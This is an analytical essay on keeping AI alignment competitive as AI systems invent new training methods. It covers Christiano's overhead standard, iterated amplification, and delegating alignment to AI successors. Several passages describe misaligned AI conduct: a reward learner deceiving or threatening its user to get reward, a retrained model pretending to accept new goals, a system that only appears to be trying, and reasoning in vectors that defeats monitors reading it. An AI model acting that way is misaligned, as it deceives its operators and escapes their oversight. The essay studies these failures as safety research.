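# Keeping alignment competitive with training methods that aligned AI systems themselves invent

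## What competitive alignment demands

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Researchers mostly study it for a particular way of building systems. For example, they take a large neural network that has learned from text, train it further on human ratings of its answers, and study how well the result does what its operators meant. But the ways of building AI change, and AI systems now do part of the research that changes them. A developer may one day have a method for building a powerful system that nobody considered when designing the alignment techniques available at the time.

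Much of the discussion of this problem goes back to Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's language model alignment team before joining the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). He wanted aligned systems to be about as cheap and as capable as anything a careless developer could build with the same resources.

### Alignment, oversight and the benchmark

The definition of alignment used here comes from *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018), which calls an AI system aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. Christiano compares an aligned system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. Such an assistant can misread an instruction, or buy apples for an employer who prefers oranges, and still count as aligned. Christiano notes that an aligned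 system could also build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, which matters a good deal once aligned systems start to build other systems.

Christiano conceded that the definition was extremely imprecise. We can't simply infer a system's motives from its training. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to infer that humans are trying to maximise it. "What H wants" is even harder to pin down, and he counted clarifying that phrase as part of the alignment problem. The definition still distinguishes a system that works against its operator from one that tries to help and fails.

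A training method is the combination of network architecture, data, objective and learning algorithm used to produce a capable system. Oversight is how people, or AI systems they trust, judge what a system does and why, both in training and in use. Examples include human raters scoring a chatbot's answers and an auditor asking a system to justify a decision, then checking the justification. Raters can only score what they can understand, so oversight that works for one training method may be useless for another.

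Christiano compares aligned systems with the unaligned benchmark, the most capable system that anyone could build with the same resources if nobody cared whether it was aligned. Overhead is the extra research, extra computation or lost performance of the aligned version relative to this benchmark. Christiano's 2017 slides, *Scalable AI control*, set the task of taking the ingredients of a benchmark AI and finding an "aligned analog" that is nearly as efficient, in a way that continues to work as the ingredients improve. An alignment technique is competitive when the systems it produces need only slightly more resources than the benchmark and perform only slightly worse.

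### Why a safe but costly system does not settle the matter

Safety by itself is easy to get. Christiano (2017), in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, suggested building a spreadsheet instead of an AI system, and added that the only question is how much one has to sacrifice. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, made a similar point about doing nothing, which cannot directly cause a catastrophe but also does nothing about the systems that other people will build.

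If a safe AI system costs more than an unsafe one of equal strength, a careful developer ends up with a weaker system than a careless rival with the same budget. Christiano expected that by default the most efficient systems would come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or perhaps from people who regard unaligned AI as a good outcome. A careful developer cannot solve this alone, because it must either fall behind or stop paying for safety and join the race. In his slides, Christiano called this an incentive to "skimp" on alignment. A developer whose aligned system matched the benchmark would not face this pressure and could copy whatever a careless rival does, which is the idea behind what Christiano calls strategy-stealing.

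*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, written by someone else but endorsed by Christiano as a reasonable representation of his views, describes the pressing case as an arms race between two countries. Each knows that powerful AI could kill everyone, but neither will accept a weaker system than the other's. If aligned systems are nearly as competitive as unaligned ones, both countries can have systems that stay under their operators' control and use them to help negotiate a treaty. In a worse outcome, the countries go to war and one wins, but humans remain in charge.

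Governments could also agree first to make every developer invest a minimum in alignment, or to restrict the kinds of AI that anyone may deploy. Christiano thought such rules would be very hard to enforce within one country and harder still between countries, since a state that handicaps its own AI industry may be overtaken by a less cautious competitor. He didn't claim that alignment must involve no loss of competitiveness, because he thought society would eventually be able and willing to accept some loss in return for reliable alignment. A smaller loss makes coordination easier, so progress on competitive alignment can partly substitute for international agreement, and vice versa.

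Alignment can also make a system less competitive in different ways. Hubinger separated training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead, from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system can do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. He thought a system trained to imitate human language might well be competitive at general decision-making but not at fine motor control. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* adds date-competitiveness, which is the extent to which a system's makers can create it sooner than competing systems, or not much later. Delay deserves particular attention when new training methods keep appearing, because an aligned version of a new kind of system can be inexpensive to train and perform well but still arrive two years after the unaligned version has spread.

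### A share of resources that shrinks towards zero

Christiano would count an alignment strategy a success if the extra resources it needs grow sublinearly, meaning more slowly than the total resources that go into AI. The fraction of resources that goes to alignment research and run-time overhead then falls towards zero as systems become more powerful.

For example, two hypothetical developers each build four generations of systems, with budgets that grow tenfold each time, from 100 units to 100,000. The first spends a fixed 20% of every budget on alignment. The second also starts at 20%, but its alignment spending grows only as the two-thirds power of the budget: *C* = 20 × (*R*/100)^(2/3), where *R* is the budget and *C* is alignment spending. Each tenfold increase in the budget then multiplies alignment spending by about 4.6.

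| Generation | Total budget | Alignment bill at a fixed 20% | Alignment bill, sublinear | Sublinear bill as a share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 200 | 93 | 9.3% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 431 | 4.3% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2% |

Although the second developer's spending on alignment rises a hundredfold, by the fourth generation it has 98 of every 100 units left for capability. The first developer still has 80, and a rival that spends nothing on alignment has all 100.

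The gap grows if each system helps to build the next. Assume, crudely, that each generation's shortfall carries over in full, so that a developer's strength relative to its rival is the product of the fractions it had left in each generation. A fixed 20% shortfall leaves it with 0.8⁴, or about 41% of the rival's strength, after four generations. The falling shortfall leaves it with 0.80 × 0.907 × 0.957 × 0.98, or about 68%. If both patterns continue for another four generations, the figures drop to 17% and 67%. A fixed shortfall keeps widening the gap for as long as the race lasts, while one that falls this fast does nearly all its damage early. Real progress may not compound so neatly, and doubling a budget rarely doubles a system's strength, so only the direction of the result should carry weight.

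The two kinds of spending in Christiano's fraction behave differently as budgets grow. A developer does a piece of research once and can use the result in every copy of the system, while run-time overhead recurs with each use. If a developer needs one checking model for every four models at work, checking takes a fifth of its running computation, however much its budget grows, until each checker can cover more models.

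Christiano aimed for no competitive penalty at all, rather than a few per cent, because it is easy to tell whether a technique is plausibly competitive and very hard to tell how far an uncompetitive one will fall short. People who settle for a penalty they think is probably small enough are therefore likely to have been too optimistic. One reader, commenting on the post, doubted that a good outcome required such strict standards. Researchers might spend years neither meeting them nor finding the obstacle that proves them impossible, when systems that fell short would have worked well enough in practice. Christiano had already answered part of this objection in the post. He saw no fundamental obstruction so far, and if there was one he wanted people to understand it so that they could prepare for a world without a fully satisfying solution. I think the reader is right that the penalty need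 not be zero, provided it is constant and small enough. On the crude arithmetic above, a developer that loses 2% in every generation still has 85% of its rival's strength after eight, while one that loses 20% has about 17%.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano proposed iterated amplification to meet this standard, and Cotra (2018) summarised it in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A person first trains an assistant by narrow and fairly safe means, such as imitation. The assistant is at first no better than the person, but it works faster and can run in many copies. In the amplification step, the person splits a hard task into parts, gives each part to a copy, and combines the answers. In Cotra's example of a personal assistant's work, one copy finds a time for the client's meetings, another orders lunch and another balances the budget. The person and the copies together do better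 than any of them alone, though slowly and at great expense. In the distillation step, the developer trains a single new system to reproduce what the whole group would have done. The new system is stronger than the old assistant, and weaker than the group but much cheaper to run. Copies of it make up the group in the next round. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, the supervision works because the group is stronger than the new system and can examine its reasoning thoroughly enough to recognise a subversive plan.

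Cotra expected the finished system to need about the same resources to run as its rivals, because it is just another trained model, but left open how much its training would need. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported early figures from five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training on correct answers, and modestly more training steps. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question into parts, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. A hand-written program stood in for the human, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether people can break up messy real tasks. Toy problems also can't establish whether the factor of two would hold at every scale. If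 it did, half of all training computation would be overhead, and amplification would fail Christiano's test.

### Agent 1 and method B

Suppose all this has gone well for a developer, which has used training method A to build an aligned system, Agent 1, at an overhead of 2%. The developer has Agent 1 do machine learning research, and it discovers method B, which trains a far stronger system at the same cost. The developer's researchers designed their alignment techniques for method A, and no one yet knows whether those techniques work on systems trained with method B. For example, the techniques may rely on people reading a system's written reasoning, while the new systems reason in a form that nobody can read.

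Agent 1 was competitive before the discovery but is not afterwards, even though it has not changed, because the unaligned benchmark is now the best system that method B can produce. If that system is ten times as strong, a developer who stays with method A for safety's sake gives up nine-tenths of the strength its money could buy, and the overhead rises from 2% to 90%. Christiano's standard explicitly covers this case, since he asked that alignment techniques not force developers to use particular methods or otherwise restrict their choices. The developer also cannot count on keeping method B to itself, because a rival with a similar system may find it too.

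One way to keep alignment competitive is to find a technique general enough to cover new training methods before anyone invents them. Christiano calls a technique scalable if it keeps working as the underlying learning improves. In 2017 he thought such a technique would be urgently needed if AI research became substantially automated, since AI capabilities might then change rapidly. Without one, alignment needs new research each time the learning improves. He considered that acceptable if the continuing work stayed small relative to the investment in capabilities, but he called this a murky question on which people are easily too optimistic.

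In 2017 he was writing about a burden on developers, which Agent 1 might take on in the example. Agent 1 is a good enough researcher to have found method B, and it is trying to do what its developer wants, which includes having an aligned successor. But an aligned system may still build an unaligned one by mistake. Must people solve alignment for method B in advance, or can Agent 1 do it?

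## Which future training methods an alignment technique can cover

Whether anyone must solve alignment for method B in advance depends on what B changes. The techniques designed for method A might work on the new systems unchanged, after a week of adjustment, or not at all. Christiano's notion of scalability helps to tell these cases apart before B arrives.

In an essay that shares the title *Scalable AI control* with his slides, Christiano wrote that scalable techniques should not only keep working as AI systems become more capable but preferably work better. By "AI control" he meant getting AI systems to do what people want to the best of their abilities, which combines alignment with competitiveness. (Researchers now mostly use the phrase for measures that limit the harm a possibly misaligned system could do.)

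He argued that a technique scales only to particular kinds of progress, because AI does not advance along a single line of capability. His examples of simple, foreseeable progress were faster computers, better optimisation and richer classes of model. Researchers could then widen the range to include methods that exist but are not yet practical, specific capabilities a future system might have, and finally developments nobody has anticipated. He thought the foreseeable kinds were hard enough for now.

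Christiano also allowed for some adjustment, since few algorithms carry over unaltered to a radically different setting. He would have been happy with a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy. He objected to techniques that depend on future researchers having insights that nobody has had yet, or on an amount of work that is unknown or large compared with all AI research. For example, a tool for monitoring a network scales if engineers can refit it to each new network in two weeks. It doesn't scale if each new network requires a new theory of how networks store information, even if somebody happens to find the theory in two weeks, because nobody could have counted on that.

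### Two techniques that do not scale

Christiano gives the example of a reinforcement learner, a system that learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Its user asks for something and presses a button to reward the system when the task is done. This works while the system is weak. If it became a world-class party planner, the user could no longer judge its plans well, so it would learn to produce plans that look good to the user but don't always make good parties. It might also learn to get rewards by deceiving or threatening the user. If its income depended on party planning instead, it would use its full skill to throw the most profitable party. As the system improves, the gap widens between how well it serves its user and how well it could pursue some other goal.

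Developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict human ratings, and then train the main system to score well on it. A comment on *The Sweet Lesson*, a post arguing that safety methods should improve with computing power, describes measurements of what happens when this training goes on for long enough. The reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward eventually falls. With the main system held at one size, a larger reward model made the two diverge less. This helps only if the reward model can grow along with the system it scores. A larger reward model also learns from the same raters, so it will copy any mistake they make consistently.

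Christiano's other example is a car that learns to drive by copying an expert. People take a few hundred milliseconds to react to brake lights, so a system that copies them will add a similar delay, even though its hardware doesn't require one. At 30 metres a second, the car travels nine metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. Learning to copy the expert better only reproduces the delay more exactly. If a rival instead gives its system the goals of driving (don't crash, ride smoothly, arrive quickly) and lets it find its own way to achieve them, the copying system will fall behind.

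An AI trained with a reward button becomes dangerous as learning improves. An AI trained to copy a human driver stays about as safe as the driver but loses to better systems. Christiano wanted techniques that stay both safe and competitive, so neither is good enough. He tried to avoid both failures with iterated amplification, in which each new system imitates a group of copies of the previous one, and that group gets stronger every round.

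### Growth, refinement and removal

Progress in training methods can be divided into three kinds by its effect on an alignment technique. In *growth*, a developer uses the same method with more computation and data. In a *refinement*, the developer finds a better learning method, but the system still learns from the same kind of feedback, such as human ratings. In a *removal*, a new method takes away something the alignment technique relied on, such as a reward signal that people set or reasoning that people can read.

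Researchers can study growth and refinement before they happen by assuming that learning is already perfect. Christiano suggested imagining a system that chooses whatever output maximises its reward signal, and asking whether the alignment technique would still work. The reward button fails this test. If a technique passes, a better optimiser can't break it by finding higher rewards, because the imagined system already gets the highest reward possible.

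The test assumes that reinforcement learning, broadly understood, will remain the dominant method, which he thought plausible but unlikely, and that nobody will get better at designing rewards, which he thought implausible. He used it to find research problems rather than to make a forecast. He compared this to working on the safety of next year's car, which an engineer does not stop doing because the company will obviously include every reasonable precaution. He guessed that doing nothing would be enough, since people would learn to build systems that do what they want by the time they could build systems that do anything.

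*The Sweet Lesson* applies similar reasoning to more recent techniques, including debate, in which AI assistants argue with each other in front of a judge. The hope is that longer and deeper debates give more confidence that the training encourages honesty. The post proposes using theory to find out whether such a procedure is safe in the limit of unlimited resources, and experiments to check whether real systems meet the conditions the theory requires. One commenter was unsure what was new in this, since researchers already spoke of scalable oversight. Another answered that scalable oversight means extending human-level supervision to systems beyond human level, and that such methods often improve with more computation even though nobody required them to.

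Assuming perfect learning determines how much reward the system earns but not why it earns it. Christiano agreed, in a discussion of reinforcement learning, that a system which gets a lot of reward in training need not be trying to get reward. Two learning methods could therefore produce systems with the same score but different motives, which might behave differently outside the training conditions. A refinement can change a system's motives even if the feedback stays the same, so a technique that covers refinements must also check what kind of system the training has produced. *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* lists adversarial training as one approach, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the system on them. Christiano thought this whole area looked really hard.

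### Four hard cases

A new training method can count as a removal for one alignment technique and a refinement for another. The table classifies four possible changes for each of three simple techniques. The entries follow from the definitions above, not from experiments.

| Change | People rate answers during training | People read the written reasoning | People test the finished system before release |
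|---|---|---|---|
| A better optimiser | Refinement | Refinement | Refinement |
| A new architecture found by automated search | Refinement | Removal, if the reasoning no longer passes through words | Refinement |
| Reasoning in vectors | Refinement | Removal | Refinement |
| Learning after release | Removal, if people no longer set the feedback | Refinement, but somebody must read every copy | Removal |

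An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its score. A better optimiser may lead the network to fool the raters in ways the old one missed. But researchers can anticipate this now, and Christiano included better optimisation in his list of foreseeable progress.

Automated search is harder to classify because developers can foresee the search but not its result. A program that tries thousands of network designs and keeps the best performers will preserve a property only by chance, because the property helps performance, or because the developer screens for it. Suppose the developer's tool detects deception by reading certain layers of a network. If the winning design has similar layers, refitting the tool is the sort of small adaptation that Christiano allowed. If the design stores information very differently, the developer needs a new idea. The developer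 could restrict the search to designs the tool can read, but would give up an unknown amount of performance.

Reasoning in vectors is a clearer case. Language models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and a reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps in words and reads them back. A developer could instead let the model pass vectors directly from one step to the next. Raters who score only final answers could carry on as before, but a monitor that reads the steps would have nothing to read. The developer might train another model to translate the vectors into words, but would then need a way to check the translations.

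Learning after release undermines pre-release testing, because the system keeps changing after it is tested. Copies that learn separately become different systems, so a test of one is weak evidence about the others. If the copies learn from whatever their users reward, the developer also loses control of the feedback. The developer could keep control by supervising each update, but this would add overhead to every running copy.

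### Techniques that dictate the training

Some alignment techniques are themselves training methods, or parts of them. Amplification and debate both specify what the system should learn from, so a better source of learning could make them uncompetitive. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* makes this argument, conjecturing that the best AI will come from the best algorithms, trained towards the best objectives in the best environments, and that a system missing any of the three will be much less competitive. If so, a developer who wants to use debate can train a system from scratch to win debates, but it will be weak. The developer can instead train the strongest possible system first and then retrain it to debate, but that system may already have goals of its own and may only pretend to accept the new ones.

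One participant in the discussion proposed training an agent and a question-answerer together, so that the question-answerer knows everything the agent knows at every point in training and each update improves both. The participant preferred this to adding the question-answerer afterwards, because one trained separately couldn't use the patterns the agent had learned from its main task and would know too little to judge the agent. When asked whether AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game *StarCraft*, would have been nearly as good if it had also learned to answer questions, the participant said this was an empirical matter that depended on two conditions. A system that plays and answers questions must be only slightly larger than one that only plays, and training must be able to find it in only slightly more time. The participant thought both were likely. If they held for every new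 training method, developers could question systems that think in vectors as a substitute for reading their reasoning, but neither condition guarantees that the answers would be honest.

The dilemma also depends on what the strongest systems are like before anyone retrains them. According to a later update in the same discussion, language models trained only to predict text had mostly turned out not to behave like agents with their own aims, so retraining them was less risky than the post had suggested. Building a general strategy on this would be a mistake. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen says he once recommended using language models with only a little further training, reasoning that they merely simulate text and are therefore safe. He came to think that this was wrong, and that he had tried too hard to adjust his views to the leading technology of the moment. Even if the premise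 had been right about those models, it would have stopped being true once a developer added a lot of reinforcement learning.

### A recipe for any design

Christiano's more ambitious aim would also have dealt with removals. He said he was looking for a transformation that turns an arbitrary AI into an aligned one, not just for an aligned AI. A correspondent asked whether he meant a procedure that would turn any AI into an equally efficient aligned AI with a fixed amount of work, and said that if so, it obviously did not exist.

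Christiano then gave a more careful version, which starts from a research programme that might produce powerful AI, such as a search for better model classes and optimisation algorithms, run on ever larger hardware. He wanted a general recipe that takes the programme's products (the hardware, the model class and the algorithms) and produces an aligned system that can compete with whatever the programme itself would build. He dropped his demand for a fixed amount of work, which he considered too strong, and asked only that the extra effort be sublinear.

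He suspected that such recipes exist for some research programmes and not for others. He was particularly worried about a translation system that might build a model of how a person judges translations and then search for the translation that the model rates highest. He conceded that this could well be an insurmountable obstruction, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible. This case is hard because the system gets its strength from searching an enormous number of outputs for one that a simulated person likes, and a thorough search may find one that the simulated person likes for a bad reason.

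Even so, he thought a proof of failure would be useful. He expected that if he could show that a research programme produces systems nobody can align, he could persuade people to treat it with care. The correspondent doubted this, because people would assume there was some other way to build a competitive aligned system.

The correspondent also pointed out that having a recipe for each of two programmes doesn't guarantee a recipe for their combination. Christiano planned to get technique A working, then B, then A and B together, giving priority to the combinations developers seemed likely to use. He expected that handling A and B separately would often, though not always, be enough to handle both at once, and he admitted that the plan had little chance without new abstractions. The number of combinations makes this difficult, since ten techniques form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. AI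 systems that invent techniques quickly would lengthen the list and make it harder to guess which combinations will matter.

### Starting from known methods

If the general recipe may be impossible, researchers have to choose which methods to work on first. In 2016 Christiano argued for starting with existing methods. He coined the term "prosaic AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that can replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, and thought someone writing in 1990 could reasonably have given 10–20% to the same group of possibilities.

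His main reason was that the work could start at once. Researchers could already write code that might produce a superhuman system if run with enough computing power, but nobody could write code for an aligned one. Building the system would not reveal any deep new fact that alignment researchers needed to wait for. If they could do no useful work on the problem now, he argued, that was itself bad news. He also thought the case mattered most if powerful AI came soon, because known methods would then be most likely to be in use. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later.

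Christiano used a simple calculation to answer the worry that researchers don't know the details of future systems. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown detail, and the most likely possibility has probability *p*. Researchers who bet on that possibility will be right with probability *p*, so knowing the answer in advance would make them at most 1/*p* times as productive. With four equally likely architectures, this is a factor of four. Christiano thought the details that mattered most were large-scale choices of architecture, of which there were few. The bound is much less reassuring if an automated search might settle on any of a thousand equally likely designs, each needing its own approach to alignment, since the factor is then a thousand.

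Christiano claimed less about AGI built on new ideas. He thought work on prosaic systems would matter less if nobody built one, but he expected whatever people did build to use many of the same techniques and inherit the problems they cause. *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* adds that a solution that works in every situation researchers can foresee is more likely to work in the ones they can't. This is reasonable for a system that adds one new idea to ten familiar ones, but it gives little assurance about the new idea, which may be what makes the system's reasoning unreadable.

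### Whether the standard is worth pursuing

Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to establish that a problem has no solution, because one has to rule out every possible solution. This difficulty also counts against his own hope of learning from failure. The reader who doubted that good outcomes need such strict standards argued that neither theory nor experiment seemed likely to give a crisp enough answer, so researchers would probably have to find a fundamental obstruction by conceptual thinking. The reader was tentatively pessimistic about this, because conceptual thinking has mattered a great deal in a few cases. Christiano was more optimistic that the search would end in either a recipe or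 a proof that none exists.

Others would not look for a complete solution in advance. According to a summary of his interview with AI Impacts, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, is more confident than MIRI that AI researchers will fix problems as they come up, and less confident that anyone can write proofs that AI systems are safe. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) says no single brilliant idea will solve the problem, even one from an AI scientist, and recommends several imperfect layers of defence before and after deployment.

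These are good reasons not to wait for the general recipe, but layered protections and fixing problems as they arise both have trouble when a new training method removes something they depend on. Layers protect against a new method only if they rely on different things. A monitor, an audit and an incident review that all require reading a system's reasoning will fail together if the system starts reasoning in vectors instead of text. Fixing problems as they arise takes time, and Christiano thought powerful AI might arrive during or after a period of acceleration, when progress would no longer be slow compared with human judgement and planning.

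People can therefore hope to prepare for growth and refinement. They can ask today what happens when learning becomes perfect, and they can work on the harder problem of checking a system's motives using the systems they have. They can also prepare for a removal they foresee, such as the move to reasoning in vectors. For a removal that nobody has foreseen, a developer needs either a recipe general enough to cover it or new alignment research after the method appears. Otherwise it must give up the method, which puts it at a disadvantage if rivals don't. Method B is a removal for any technique that relies on reading a system's reasoning. If the developer has no general recipe, and its own researchers are too slow to find a new technique before a rival uses method B, Agent 1 has to find one.

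## The argument that aligned systems can align their successors

The delegation argument is that people need only align AI systems good enough to align their own successors. In the example, the developer's researchers align Agent 1, which then works out how to align systems trained with method B. One of those systems, Agent 2, does the same for the next method. If this works, nobody has to foresee method B, and it matters much less whether a general recipe for alignment exists.

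### How Christiano divided the work

Researchers at MIRI studied a version of this problem when it was still purely theoretical. Christiano's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, a post on the reference website Arbital, describes the problem as how to build an agent that is willing to modify itself and will very probably pursue the same goal afterwards. The main difficulty is that an agent can't formally trust its own reasoning, in the sense of believing that everything it believes is true, so it is hard to see how it could vouch for a modified version of itself.

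Christiano thought people did not have to answer such questions on behalf of every later system. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (August 2019), he considered a case in which people build an AI, that AI builds another, and the second one wants to destroy everything. He said that preventing this was "not my job", though he thought MIRI would probably count it as part of its own.

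He gave two reasons. First, the system facing the later problem would be much smarter than people and would have a reasonable chance of solving it, so work done today was less likely to decide the outcome. Second, he wanted to work on a problem with clear boundaries. For example, an AI might make mistakes when building a nuclear reactor, but he thought experts on nuclear waste should handle part of that problem and AI researchers the rest. He still hoped his research would "help the future AI align the next AI", in the same way it would help people, but he was not trying to write a constitution for the first system that would guarantee the behaviour of all later ones.

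He also doubted that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems, makes alignment as hard as people often supposed. He expected that after a few large modifications, the systems would be so far ahead of people that today's work would be obsolete, and that they would know the details of their own situation. He aimed to leave them roughly as well placed as people are now. They might even agree among themselves not to build anything more dangerous, instead of solving the problem.

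These remarks concern successors in general. Christiano was more guarded about new kinds of algorithm, saying that aligning a different one is potentially a different problem, though with many subproblems in common. He came closest to describing a change of training method in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in the comments on *Paul's research agenda FAQ*. In the very long run, he expected AI systems to replace trial and error as the way to produce new systems. Alignment would then continue because the AI doing the optimising was benign. But he agreed that the first system, which ordinary training produces, has to work.

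The FAQ also leaves some of the hardest problems until after the first aligned assistants exist. In its scenario of an arms race between two countries, if they reach a treaty, researchers use the peace that follows to solve foundational safety problems and build a provably safe self-improving AI. In a 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano called the dangers of that later period the risks of "the civilization that we become", which AI systems would largely run. He distinguished them from the dangers of the early transition, when AI systems are not yet competent enough to help much and people must do most of the work.

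This is hard to square with Christiano's objection to alignment techniques that depend on insights nobody has had yet. The delegation argument accepts that each new training method may require such insights and relies on AI systems to have them. Christiano objected partly because the amount of future work is unknown, and it remains unknown if AI systems do the work. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 copies of Agent 1, and 200 of them can find a way to align each new method in the time that the other 800 take to discover the next one. A fifth of the research labour is then overhead, and Christiano's standard requires that share to fall as systems improve. Using AI researchers makes both alignment work and capability research cheaper, so it need not reduce that share.

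Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was comfortable with alignment needing a lot of tinkering, as long as the tinkering didn't grow in proportion to the cost of the AI project and could be done alongside it. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment is the kind of task that scales well, but he also gave significant weight to the possibility that it would need a lot of improvised work indefinitely.

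### Leike's minimal viable product

In March 2022, Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed delegation as a research strategy on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. His post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, borrows a term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Here the product is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. Leike argued that humanity can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that finding a permanent solution to alignment may not be one of them, but that people could instead build something that helps them find it.

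The system wouldn't need to be smarter than the best human experts. It could work faster and try more ideas in parallel. Leike asked what the best of a million alignment ideas from a future language model would look like. He thought a shortage of talented people was the main limit on alignment research. If AI systems could do the work, an organisation could make progress by buying computing power.

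The product would also be easier to align than a general assistant. It could do research without acting in the physical world or using the open internet, and it wouldn't have to reveal everything it knew, as long as it was sometimes helpful. Leike thought that existing techniques, such as training on human feedback, might be enough if people could recognise a good alignment proposal, perhaps with AI help. The main danger, he said, is that a system able to do this research may be very similar to one that speeds up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment.

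One participant in the post's discussion listed what the plan requires. Researchers must build models that can do alignment research but are not dangerous, and align them well enough to get useful work out of them. They must do this before anyone builds models that need more alignment progress than these do. The models must also be available for long enough, or speed up the work enough, to produce about as much progress as all previous alignment research.

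Another participant saw the approach as a significant reason for optimism but thought it could fail in many ways. AI systems might be better at causing trouble than at alignment. Some research has to happen in sequence, so a late burst of AI labour might not make up for work that people could have done earlier. Alignment might also be insoluble, and people would respond better if they learned this early. The participant thought that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly.

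In 2023 OpenAI adopted a plan of this kind. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever would try to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years by building a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike said at the time that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people. He thought people could avoid that question because aligning the next generation of systems was substantially easier.

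Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) compares two paths to an aligned superintelligence and argues for the second. On the first, humans work out how to build one by themselves. On the second, they start by building AI systems that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research, at or above the level of top human experts. Anyone who can align a superintelligence can also align something weaker, so if the first path is open, the second should be too. The reverse doesn't hold, since people may be able to align an expert-level researcher but not a superintelligence. Carlsmith also points out that nobody expects humans to build superintelligence unaided. People expect AI systems to automate capability research step by step, so it is natural to ask for the same in alignment.

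*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* reaches the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It argues that companies planning to have AI solve alignment are admitting that they can't solve it themselves, and are relying on a technique nobody has used for a problem of unknown difficulty. Leike had already granted most of the first point. The second is stronger, but it also applies to leaving the research to humans, since people don't know how difficult the problem is for them either. Carlsmith's comparison shows that delegation is at least as good as having people do all the research before building superintelligence, but not that it is better than not building superintelligence at all.

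### Six premises

The delegation argument depends on six premises:

1. People can align one generation of AI systems that is able to do alignment research.
2. That generation can align the next, even if a new training method produces it.
3. People can tell whether it has succeeded.
4. The means of alignment is ready before anyone uses the new method on dangerous systems.
5. Alignment work keeps pace with capability work.
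6. The aligned successor is cheap enough that developers choose it.

Suppose Agent 1 discovers method B in March. Premise 1 holds if Agent 1 is trying to do what the developer wants and is good enough at research to study both how method B's systems behave and how capable they are. If Agent 1 only appears to be trying, the developer already has an alignment problem, and Agent 1's behavior in March may not reveal it.

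If premise 1 holds, Agent 1 looks for a way to align systems that reason in vectors. In April it proposes a second network that translates the vectors into words, so that people can continue to monitor the reasoning. Premise 2 fails if the translator misses something and Agent 2 acquires a goal that Agent 1 didn't intend, which can happen even if Agent 1 sincerely tried to align it. Premise 3 fails if the developer's staff can't tell a faithful translation from one that only reads well, and so have to trust Agent 1.

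The remaining premises can fail even if the translator is excellent. Premise 4 fails if a rival discovers method B and trains a dangerous system with it in May, before the translator is ready in August. Premise 5 fails if other copies of Agent 1 have found methods C and D by August, each of which needs its own translator, and the list of unaligned methods keeps growing. If the translator doubles the cost of running Agent 2, the developer's managers may release Agent 2 without it, in which case premise 6 fails.

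Premises 4 and 6 can fail even if a developer does everything right, because both depend on what its rivals do. People have to align the first system only once, but the other five premises have to hold again for each new method that breaks the old techniques. If the six premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, there would be about a 53% chance that all six held for a single method. The 90% figure is only an illustration, and the premises aren't independent, since a developer with a year to spare would find most of them easier to meet. But the calculation shows that the argument can be doubtful even if each premise is plausible.

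### Whether the first system is already too dangerous

Yudkowsky disputed premise 1 in his comment on the FAQ. He argued that a person with an IQ of 100 will not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140, even in a thousand years. On his view, an AI that can build aligned successors better than ordinary training does must be very smart, so people would first have to build this dangerous system. They would have only gradient descent, the usual optimiser, to align it, and Yudkowsky did not think this was good enough.

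He expected a trained system to do mostly what its training rewarded, but to behave strangely on some inputs that look normal. Image classifiers already had this flaw, and he didn't believe that any feasible amount of computing power would remove it. He was also suspicious of roundabout solutions, which he compared to making an aeroplane by learning to build birds and then joining them into larger and larger platforms. Someone who understands flight well enough to do that can build the aeroplane directly, and he thought that someone who could build a chain of systems that each align the next could likewise align the final system directly.

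The FAQ proposes starting with a much weaker system that answers questions after learning from a source such as Wikipedia. Its developers limit how long it may reflect, so that it can't do anything dangerous without its overseer recognising the danger. Its abilities then grow through iterated amplification. The FAQ suggests that weak reasoners can get far with enough time. It supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 could prove Fermat's last theorem from arithmetic alone in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ multiplies the time by 100. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion.

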